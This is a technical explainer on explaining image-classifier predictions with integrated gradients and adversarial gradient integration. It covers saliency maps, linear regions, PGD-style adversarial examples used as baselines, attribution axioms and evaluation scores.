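# Adversarial gradient integration: explaining neural network predictions by integrating gradients from adversarial examples

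## Gradients as explanations, and how nonlinearity misleads them

Adversarial gradient integration (AGI) is a method for explaining why a neural network assigned an image to a particular class. It scores each pixel's contribution to the result by adding up gradients along a path between the image and an altered copy that the network misclassifies. *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) proposed it as a replacement for integrated gradients, an older method that follows a straight line from a hand-picked starting image. Both methods add up gradients along a path because a single gradient, taken at the image itself, is the easiest explanation to compute but can be badly wrong.

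### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function. Its input is a list of pixel values, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 of them, since each position has a red, a green and a blue value. Its output is one number per class. The raw number for class $c$ is that class's logit, $S_c$. Most classifiers then convert the logits with the softmax formula,

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k},$$

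which yields values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities. If a three-class model produces logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, the softmax probabilities come to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

Logits and probabilities always rank the same class first, but a class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits. Suppose a change to the image lowers the dog and fox logits by 1 each and leaves the cat logit at 4. The cat probability still rises from 0.84 to 0.94. An explanation of a class's probability is therefore partly an explanation of why the other classes scored lower. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose logits for this reason when they searched for images that maximise a class's output.

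An attribution is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to the output. For images, the features are pixels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that one output number can be divided among 150,528 inputs in infinitely many ways. Every method therefore needs a further principle to choose one division.

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model relies on, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier predicts "car" largely because it detects road, a faithful attribution highlights the road. A test that compares the highlighted pixels with a hand-drawn box around the car would count this faithful attribution as wrong.

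### Why the gradient is enough for a linear model

The gradient of a class score with respect to the input is the list of slopes $\partial S_c / \partial x_j$. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes as pixel $j$ increases and the other pixels stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. Simonyan and colleagues created the saliency map, an image made by taking the absolute value of each slope and keeping the largest of the three colour values at each position. The plain gradient at the input is now also called a saliency map.

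They motivated the map with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, in which the weights $w$ are the gradient. For example, a model with two pixels could be $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$, whose gradient is (3, −2) at every input. At the input (1, 0.5), multiplying each slope by its pixel value gives contributions of 3 and −1. These and the constant 1 add up to exactly the model's output, 3.

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) objects that the gradient of a linear classifier is the same for every image, so by itself it cannot show which pixels mattered in a particular one. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values addresses this, because a pixel with a value of 0 adds nothing to the score, however large its weight. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that the output and gradient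 at a single point completely determine a linear function.

For a deep network Simonyan and colleagues relied on a first-order Taylor approximation. Near the image $x$,

$$S_c(x') \approx S_c(x) + \nabla S_c(x)^\top (x' - x),$$

so the network behaves like a linear model whose weights are the local gradient. Everything then depends on how far "near" extends.

### A flat stretch and a kink

Most of the networks in this literature get their nonlinearity from the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a network with one input and one such unit to show what can go wrong:

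$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

Below $x = 1$ the unit outputs $1 - x$, so $f(x) = x$ and the slope is 1. Above $x = 1$ the unit outputs 0, so $f(x) = 1$ and the slope is 0. At $x = 2$, the gradient and the gradient times the input are both 0. Yet moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1, and the whole rise is due to $x$ because it is the only input.

The zero gradient correctly shows that a small change to $x$ would not alter the output at this point. But the input's contribution depends on which other input it is compared with. For example, $x = 2$ contributes 1 relative to 0 but nothing relative to 1.5. Integrated gradients makes this comparison by averaging the slopes between a chosen starting point and the input.

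Researchers call the flat stretch saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as a flattening of the model's output around the input. Softmax also causes saturation. With two classes, the slope of the probability $P$ equals $P(1-P)$ times the slope of the difference between the logits. That factor is 0.25 at $P = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $P = 0.99$, so a confident prediction has a nearly flat probability even where the logits are steep. In the two-class case, this is less harmful than saturation in a ReLU, because softmax shrinks every pixel's slope by the same factor and preserves their ranking, while a saturated ReLU can remove one pixel's slope without affecting its neighbour's.

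The function $f$ has a kink at $x = 1$, where the gradient is undefined because the slope is 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Software still returns a value there, which depends on its convention for the derivative of a ReLU at zero. Pan and colleagues count this among the faults of saliency maps. An input almost never lands exactly on a kink, so the convention seldom matters. The bigger problem is that inputs of 0.999 and 1.001 get opposite explanations even though their outputs are practically the same.

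### One gradient for each small region

Real networks contain thousands or millions of such units, and the same thing happens in many dimensions. Fix the on or off state of every ReLU, and each layer becomes a linear map plus a constant, so the whole network up to the logits does too. The inputs that share one pattern of states form a region with flat sides, a linear region, and inside it the gradient is constant. Two pixels and two units are enough to see the effect. Let

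$$h(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | on | on | (3, −1) |
| (0.6, 0.3) | on | off | (2, −2) |
| (0.6, 0.7) | off | on | (1, 1) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | off | off | (0, 0) |

Increasing the second pixel lowers the output in the first two regions, raises it in the third, and has no effect in the fourth. Each gradient is accurate within its own region but doesn't reliably indicate the gradient in the next.

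*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, though a trained network may have far fewer. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) counted the regions of trained networks on a plane through three images of different classes. They found 12,817 regions for a classifier trained on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and 78,178 for one trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing. The two networks differ in size, so the images alone do not explain the gap, but even the lower count is large for a plane through three small grey images.

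For explanations, the distance from an image to the edge of its region matters more than the total number of regions. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, computed this distance exactly for a four-layer network that classified 98% of MNIST digits correctly. Each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different region with its own gradient, and the median distance to the nearest edge was about 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one grey level moves the image about 0.004, more than six times that distance, though not necessarily towards the nearest edge.

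Crossing the edge of a region flips one unit among many, so the gradient may change little. *REALM* (2026), which fits simple models to ReLU networks, relies on this to merge many regions into a few larger ones in which the network is approximately linear. But the small changes add up. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes a "shattered gradient" effect in deep networks, where the gradient varies much faster than the prediction and locally resembles white noise. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.

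Günther and colleagues proved this formally. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict at other inputs. Gradients are informative for linear functions, but they become fully uninformative if the functions can also include arbitrarily small differentiable perturbations. Seeing the gradient then rules out no predictions that were previously possible at any finite set of other points. The proof changes the function only in a tiny neighbourhood of the input to give it the required gradient there. Gradients become informative again if there is a limit on how fast they can change.

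The theorem shows that the value of saliency maps depends on an assumption about smoothness. It does not prove that saliency maps of real networks are uninformative, because it concerns tabular data and whole classes of functions, while a trained image classifier is one particular function that nobody designed to mislead. But the measurements by Lee and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to make that assumption hold. When they trained the same kind of network with a penalty that pushes region edges away from the data, the median distance from the data to an edge rose to about 0.009, and accuracy was still 98%.

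### Decision boundaries and adversarial examples

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's predicted class changes. Between two classes $a$ and $b$, it lies where $S_a(x) = S_b(x)$ and no other class scores higher. In a linear model, this boundary is flat, and the gradient of $S_a - S_b$ is perpendicular to it at every input. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of many flat pieces at different angles, and the gradient at an image may not be perpendicular to any nearby piece.

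An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that the model assigns it a different class. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that changes too small to see could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to produce such inputs in one step. Let $L(x, y)$ be the training loss, which is large when the model gives the true class $y$ a low probability. Then

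$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. Attacks use the sign because, under a limit on each pixel separately, the loss rises fastest to first order when every pixel moves by the full amount in its own helpful direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step and computes a fresh gradient each time. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard,

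$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class can use gradient ascent to increase that class's output instead of the loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

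Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around the same image. The final losses were almost equal, but the end points were far apart, in directions nearly at right angles. So an image has many adversarial examples, and which one an attack finds depends on where it starts.

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, which seems to conflict with the evidence of shattered gradients. Both can be true if errors average out. Over a short step, the sum of 150,528 small effects can stay fairly close to the value predicted from the gradient, even though the individual slopes are noisy. The success of gradient attacks is therefore no evidence that saliency maps are faithful, because an attack needs only the sum to be accurate, while an attribution relies on the individual slopes.

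### Insertion and deletion scores

Nobody knows the true attribution for a real network, so researchers test a ranking of pixels by using it to alter the image. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two scores that do this. The deletion score removes pixels from the image, highest-ranked first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the ranking is good, the probability drops quickly and the area under its curve is small. The insertion score adds pixels in the same order to an image without detail. A good ranking then makes the probability rise quickly, so the area is large.

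Take an image of four pixels that some method ranks A, B, C, D, and a model with these invented probabilities:

| Pixels processed | Deletion: pixels left | Probability | Insertion: pixels shown | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 0.90 | none | 0.10 |
| 1 | B, C, D | 0.50 | A | 0.40 |
| 2 | C, D | 0.20 | A, B | 0.70 |
| 3 | D | 0.10 | A, B, C | 0.80 |
| 4 | none | 0.10 | A, B, C, D | 0.90 |

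Each step covers a quarter of the image. Joining the points with straight lines, so that the first and last values count half, gives the areas:

$$\text{deletion} = 0.25 \times (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.325$$

$$\text{insertion} = 0.25 \times (0.05 + 0.40 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.45) = 0.60$$

A method that ranked the same pixels D, C, B, A would pass through the same partial images in reverse. Its deletion score would be 0.60 and its insertion score 0.325, both worse. The scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so a method that gives A nearly all the credit scores the same as one that spreads the credit almost evenly, as long as both rank the pixels in the same order.

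The replacement for a missing pixel also affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues delete to a constant value but insert into a blurred copy of the image, because sharp-edged patches on a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, the classifier may classify an oval patch as a balloon. Blurring raised the insertion scores of every method they tried. Pan and colleagues insert into a blank image. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to tests of this kind, since a probability may fall merely because the damaged image is unlike anything in the training data. The model's confidence also affects the scores, because the deletion curve starts and the insertion curve ends at the probability of the intact image. Two methods' scores are therefore comparable only for the same network, images and way of blanking out pixels.

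## Integrated gradients and its two free choices

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along the straight line to the input from a starting image called the baseline, which is usually all black. For a model output $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of pixel $j$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha .$$

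The integral is the average slope for pixel $j$ along the line, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from the baseline to the photograph. With a black baseline, the images between the two ends are darkened copies of the photograph. At $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, every pixel has half its original brightness.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced images:

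$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) \approx (x_j - x'_j)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. A translation model, which was more nonlinear, took 100 to 1,000 steps.

The method gives a nonzero attribution in the earlier example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0. From a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in the output. Approximating the integral with a sum gives 0.8 with five steps and 0.96 with 25.

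### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG from a list of properties, or axioms, that they thought any attribution method should have.

Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one pixel and their outputs differ, that pixel gets some credit. It also requires that a pixel that never affects the function's output gets no credit. The plain gradient fails the first requirement in the example above.

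Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently. Gradient-based methods have this property because the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods, lack it because they pass finite differences back through the layers in place of gradients, and the chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences.

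Linearity requires that if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Symmetry requires that two pixels get equal credit if swapping them never changes the model's output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

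$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_j (x_j - x'_j)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}.$$

Integrating a slope gives back the total change, so

$$F(x) - F(x') = g(1) - g(0) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j(x).$$

Users can therefore tell that the sum needs more steps if the attributions don't add up to the difference in output. The first part of sensitivity also follows, because if only one pixel differs from the baseline, it must receive the whole difference.

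The original proof assumed only that $F$ is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out that this is too weak. For example, Cantor's staircase rises from 0 to 1 even though its slope is 0 almost everywhere. Their corrected proof requires a limit on how fast the output can change, which ReLU networks satisfy, and a path that does not run along a kink. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along a kink of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, and neither partial derivative exists anywhere on that line.

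### Where to start and which way to go

Nothing in the derivation of completeness depends on the line being straight. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be any smooth path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The general path integral is

$$A_j^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{d\gamma_j(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha ,$$

where the second factor is the rate at which pixel $j$ changes along the path. On a straight line that rate is always $x_j - x'_j$, and the formula becomes IG. Every method of this form is a path method, and every path method satisfies completeness. The user still has to choose the start $x'$ and the route $\gamma$.

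The starting point and the path both affect the credit each pixel gets, even for the product of two pixels, $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the input (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas use this function to show the effect of the path. For a path from (0, 0), the credit of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the credit of $x_2$ is the area above it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the same function in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* to show the effect of the starting point.

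| Start | Route to (1, 1) | Credit of $x_1$ | Credit of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 0) | curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (0, 0) | first $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | straight line | 0 | 1 |

The output is 0 at both starting points, so the credits in each row add up to 1. Completeness therefore gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

### What the uniqueness theorem covers

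Sundararajan and colleagues narrowed the choice by first applying a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing a project's cost among its participants. As they state it, path methods are the only methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second part of sensitivity. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry.

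The proof of the second step uses the effect in the table. Suppose two pixels start equal and end equal, but one moves ahead of the other along part of the path. We can then build a model that behaves like the product of the two pixels on that part and is constant elsewhere. Swapping the pixels never changes this model's output, yet the pixel that lags behind gets more credit. A path that gives interchangeable pixels equal credit in every possible model must therefore keep such pixels equal throughout.

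This argument assumes that the path doesn't depend on the model. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) defends a path that does, by pointing out that for one given function, other paths may also treat symmetric pixels equally. AGI's path depends on the model too, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. However, linearity no longer holds for such paths, because two models and their sum will generally each have a different path.

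Even among paths fixed in advance, the straight line is not the only one that qualifies. The symmetry axiom applies only to pixels with equal values at both ends, and Lerma and Lucas show that nothing forces the path to be straight for the rest. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives a simple counterexample,

$$\gamma_j(t) = x'_j + (x_j - x'_j)\,t^{(x_j - x'_j)^2},$$

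in which pixels that travel the same distance stay level and others do not. At $t = 0.5$, a pixel on its way from 0 to 1 has reached 0.5, while one on its way from 0 to 0.5 has already reached 0.42 instead of 0.25. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) accepts that such paths are easy to produce, although none is as simple as a straight line. Lerma and Lucas call their own example artificial and see no reason to use a curve without some justification.

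The theorem also doesn't rule out averages over several paths, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the pixels from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order. It satisfies the same axioms as IG but can produce different attributions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the whole line, while Shapley–Shubik gives each pixel half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either attribution.

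The theorem also takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't help in choosing one. That choice has caused more trouble in practice.

### Pixels that match the baseline

If a pixel has the same value in the input and the baseline, the factor $x_j - x'_j$ is 0, so the pixel's attribution is 0 however much the model relies on it. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero attribution, and nearly black pixels get very little.

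The usual advice for choosing a baseline does not prevent this. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to 0 and which conveys "a complete absence of signal". Consider a model that looks for a dark object against a bright background, $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$, and the input (1, 0), which gives an output of 1. The output is 0 for both a black baseline (0, 0) and a white one (1, 1), so both pass the output check. From black, only $x_1$ changes, so the bright background gets all the credit, while from white, only $x_2$ changes, so the dark object gets it all. Both attributions are correct for their baselines, but a user who asks why the model gave this output has no obvious reason to choose black over white.

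Real classifiers show the same pattern. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) reports that IG maps with a black baseline mostly fail to highlight dark objects. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) compares a black baseline with a white one on photographs of dogs. More of the dog's pixels received credit when the baseline had the opposite colour to the dog, and the credit moved to the background when the colours matched.

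They then used a photograph of a black dog and a white dog together, which the network had classified as a Labrador retriever. IG with a black baseline suggested that the white dog's body supported this prediction, and it gave the black dog a mixture of positive and negative scores. The prediction changed to English foxhound when they edited out the black dog, but stayed the same when they edited out the white dog. The prediction therefore depended on the black dog, which was the part of the photograph that IG with the black baseline had explained worst. This is only one photograph, and editing an image can itself mislead a classifier, but the edits do test the explanation against the model's behaviour.

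Pan and colleagues' example is weaker evidence. In a photograph of an Indian elephant whose body is in shadow, IG with a black baseline leaves the body unmarked, while AGI highlights it. The formula explains why IG gives these pixels little credit. But Pan and colleagues compared the two maps by eye, and a map that covers the whole elephant is more faithful only if the classifier relied on the whole elephant.

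They also object more generally that the choice of baseline is arbitrary, because if a black image and an image of white noise both convey no signal, there is no clear reason to prefer black. Sundararajan and colleagues agree that noise would also qualify, and mention an aesthetic reason for using black, which is that it may give cleaner pictures of edges. In the same passage they warn against using an adversarial example as the baseline, which AGI later did.

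### Noise along the line

Critics also object to the images along the line. Goh and colleagues note that an all-black image is a statistical outlier for most trained classifiers. The training data may contain nothing like the first images on the line, so there is little reason to trust the network's gradients there.

Completeness constrains only the slope along the line, and the gradient can be far larger than that. Suppose two pixels both rise by 0.1 at a point where their slopes are 50 and −49. The output rises by only 0.1, but the pixels receive attributions of 5 and −4.9. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different steps tend to point in similar directions, so these errors build up over a long path instead of mostly cancelling, as independent errors would.

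For the photograph plotted in the paper, the output hardly changed after $\alpha = 0.3$, yet the gradient stayed large up to $\alpha = 1$. This is good evidence that the gradient is noisy. It is only weak evidence that unnatural images cause the noise, since the last images on the line are almost identical to the photograph. A path made only of natural images could still pick up this noise.

### Remedies that keep the integral

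One response to the arbitrary baseline is to use many. Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues published in 2021, draws baselines from the training data and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{EG}_j(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\!\left[(x_j - x'_j)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\right].$$

Each draw combines a random training image, which serves as the baseline, with a random point on the line between that image and the input. The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. A black pixel can now receive credit, because the same pixel is not black in most training images. The drawback is that a stable average requires many gradients.

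Goh and colleagues tried the same idea with images of random noise as baselines. They replaced the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with noise and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's output as it fell, where a smaller area is better. With DenseNet121 as the classifier, switching from a black baseline to one noise baseline lowered the area from 23.6 to 21.5. Averaging over five noise baselines made the maps smoother but left the area at 21.5. Some of the improvement may come from the test itself, since the patches and the baselines contain the same kind of noise.

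Kapishnikov and colleagues used a different score, which measures how well the attributions separate the pixels that human annotators marked from the rest. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaging IG over two random baselines, instead of using a black one, raised the score from 0.655 to 0.689 on ImageNet photographs but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.791 on retina scans. This score can penalise a faithful map, as the hand-drawn box around a car can, when the network relies on pixels that the annotators didn't mark.

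Kapishnikov and colleagues' Guided IG keeps the black baseline but changes the path. At each step it finds the pixels with the smallest absolute slopes, typically the lowest 10% of those that have not yet reached their final values. It moves only these towards the input, then recomputes the gradient. It leaves pixels with steep slopes until later, when their slopes may have settled. A pixel that is black in the photograph never moves, so it still gets no credit.

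On the same ImageNet photographs, Guided IG scored 0.712 against 0.655 for IG, but on the retina scans it scored 0.619 against IG's 0.833. A path that follows the model's gradients can evidently stray too far from the straight line, because when Kapishnikov and colleagues forced it to return to that line at 20 points, the retina score rose to 0.863. The ImageNet score fell slightly, to 0.696.

Two methods from 2026 change the weighting or the route without looking at the model. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average IG over baselines drawn from the line between the original baseline and the input. They prove that this equals a single integral with a weight. If the draws are uniform, the weight is $\alpha$, so gradients near the black end count least:

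$$\mathrm{PSIG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions now add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the line, so completeness no longer holds. Kamalov and colleagues prove that the weight cuts the variance caused by independent gradient noise to one third of its original value, and they confirm this on three small functions with artificial noise. But the weight also shrinks the attributions. For a linear model it halves them, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise becomes slightly larger relative to the signal. In the ReLU example the attribution drops from 1 to 0.25, because the output rises only in the half of the line nearer the baseline. The factor $x_j - x'_j$ remains, so black pixels still get no attribution.

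*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the order in which parts of the image appear along the path. It uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the image and the baseline into a sum of simple patterns ranked by size. The path adds the largest patterns first, so broad shapes tend to appear before fine texture. The method still satisfies completeness and takes only about 16% longer than IG.

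Kim and colleagues compared the methods by insertion score minus deletion score, where higher is better:

| Images and classifier | IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.251 | 0.342 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.281 | 0.374 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.303 | 0.378 |
| Flowers, VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.259 | 0.322 |

All three methods start from a black image, so their scores differ only because of the path. On ImageNet, the spectral path roughly doubled IG's score for two of the three classifiers. On flower photographs with VGG16, it made almost no difference, and Guided IG did worse than IG.

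Kim and colleagues list the fixed baseline as a limitation of their method, though their path slightly reduces its effect. A partial sum of patterns can move a black pixel away from black before later patterns bring it back, so the pixel can receive some credit.

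## The argument for starting from adversarial examples

If no blank image is clearly the right baseline, it might be possible to find one using the model itself. Pan and colleagues therefore start from an adversarial example. They justify this choice with a view of what a classifier does, then argue that the attack used to find the baseline also gives the right path to integrate along. A final assumption connects the result to IG. Their view of classification is sound, but it supports the method less directly than they suggest, and their argument about the path is wrong.

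### Telling one class from the others

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a koala. Pan and colleagues propose to explain this by what distinguishes the photograph from each false class, such as polecat or toilet tissue. Pan bases this view on the softmax formula in the doctoral dissertation *Interpretable Machine Learning and Applications* (2022), treating the formula as a collection of two-class decisions.

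The idea of explaining by contrast is older than AGI. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) proposed asking "Why P, rather than Q?" instead of "Why P?". The main reason, which Wang and Wang (2022) give in *Why Not Other Classes?*, is that features important for one class may be important for others too. A beak, for example, is evidence for every species of bird, so a map that highlights it does not explain why the network chose one species over another.

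Pan and colleagues derive the link between the true class $t$ and the false classes from the fact that softmax probabilities sum to 1. The sum never changes, so its gradient is 0:

$$\sum_i P_i(x) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_i \nabla P_i(x) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \nabla P_t(x) = -\sum_{i \neq t} \nabla P_i(x).$$

If a small change to the image raises the koala probability by 0.01, the probabilities of the other classes must fall by 0.01 in total. To first order, explaining the rise in the true class's probability is therefore the same as explaining the fall in all the others.

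This doesn't work for logits, because their sum need not be constant. For example, a model with one pixel $x$ could have the logits $S_a = 2x$ and $S_b = x$. Their slopes are 2 and 1, so both logits rise together. The probabilities at $x = 0$ have slopes of 0.25 and −0.25, which cancel as the identity requires.

Writing out the softmax gradient shows where the contrast comes from:

$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1-P_t)\Big(\nabla S_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla S_s\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{\exp S_s}{\sum_{k \neq t} \exp S_k}.$$

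The bracket is the true class's logit gradient minus a weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients. With the earlier logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, the weights are 0.73 for dog and 0.27 for fox. The gradient of the cat probability therefore mostly reflects how the cat logit changes relative to the dog logit, the higher of the other two.

Wang and Wang proposed this weighted contrast as an explanation method. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. One experiment used photographs for which a network trained to classify bird species gave the second most likely species a probability above 0.1. Eriksson and colleagues kept the regions that an explanation marked as favouring that second species, blurred the rest, and measured the second species' share of the two leading species' combined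 probability.

That share was 0.288 for the intact photographs. Grad-CAM scores regions using the activations and gradients of a late layer. With this method, the share rose to 0.461 when the explanation used the logit and to 0.759 when it used the probability. The contrastive version was much better at finding the regions that distinguish the two species.

This is good evidence for explaining by contrast, but the experiment involved no adversarial examples. Differentiating a probability, or the difference between two logits, is enough to get a contrastive explanation, and IG can do this from a black baseline. The discrimination view is therefore a reason to choose a particular output to explain, but the choice of starting point needs a separate argument.

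Pan and colleagues illustrate their version with a photograph of a koala on a tree. When AGI contrasts koala with toilet tissue, it highlights only the animal. When it contrasts koala with polecat, it also highlights part of the trunk. They suggest that the trunk matters in the second case because koalas live in trees and polecats do not. But toilet tissue is not found in trees either, so the same reasoning would predict a highlighted trunk in both maps. The example shows that the explanation changes with the rival class, but it does not establish their reason for the change.

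### An adversarial example as the baseline

Pan and colleagues first considered descending from the image along the gradient of the true class's output. Ideally, this would lead to a neutral point where all class outputs are equal, so nobody would have to pick a baseline by hand. In practice, lowering the true class's output usually raises that of one false class instead of spreading the probability evenly. They therefore chose to aim at one false class at a time, stop when the network predicts it, and use the resulting adversarial example as the baseline.

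In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) later returned to the neutral point. Their method changes the image step by step to move the network's prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes.

Pan and colleagues argue that an adversarial example is well defined, unlike a baseline that "conveys no signal". They define it as the closest altered image that the network assigns to the chosen false class. Given a measure of distance, this definition leaves little room for subjective choice. But their attack follows the gradient until the predicted class changes, rather than searching for the closest such image, so the end point depends on the step size and the route. The repeated attacks by Mądry and colleagues showed how widely such end points can differ for a single image.

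Pan later acknowledged the problem, writing that a slightly different initialisation could produce a completely different attack path. The dissertation describes both IG and AGI as depending on a baseline and a path, whether a person picks them or an algorithm generates them. AGI replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of an attack and its settings. It still has an advantage over using a black image as the baseline, because the attack can change black pixels and so give them credit.

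The new baseline also changes the total that the attributions divide up. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) separates the two choices in any path method. The baseline determines the total, and changing the path between fixed end points only moves credit from one pixel to another. Suppose a network gives koala a probability of 0.9 for the photograph, 0.01 for a black image and 0.4 for an adversarial example classified as a polecat. IG from black divides up 0.89, while AGI divides up 0.5. Neither total is more correct, because each compares the photograph with a different image.

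Four years earlier, Sundararajan and colleagues had warned against adversarial baselines. They imagined explaining the class "elephant" from an image of something else, such as a microscope, slightly altered so that its elephant score is zero. This baseline passes the check for a near-zero output, but its own artifacts can appear in the attributions. To avoid this, they asked for a baseline without signal, so that the attributions would reflect only the input.

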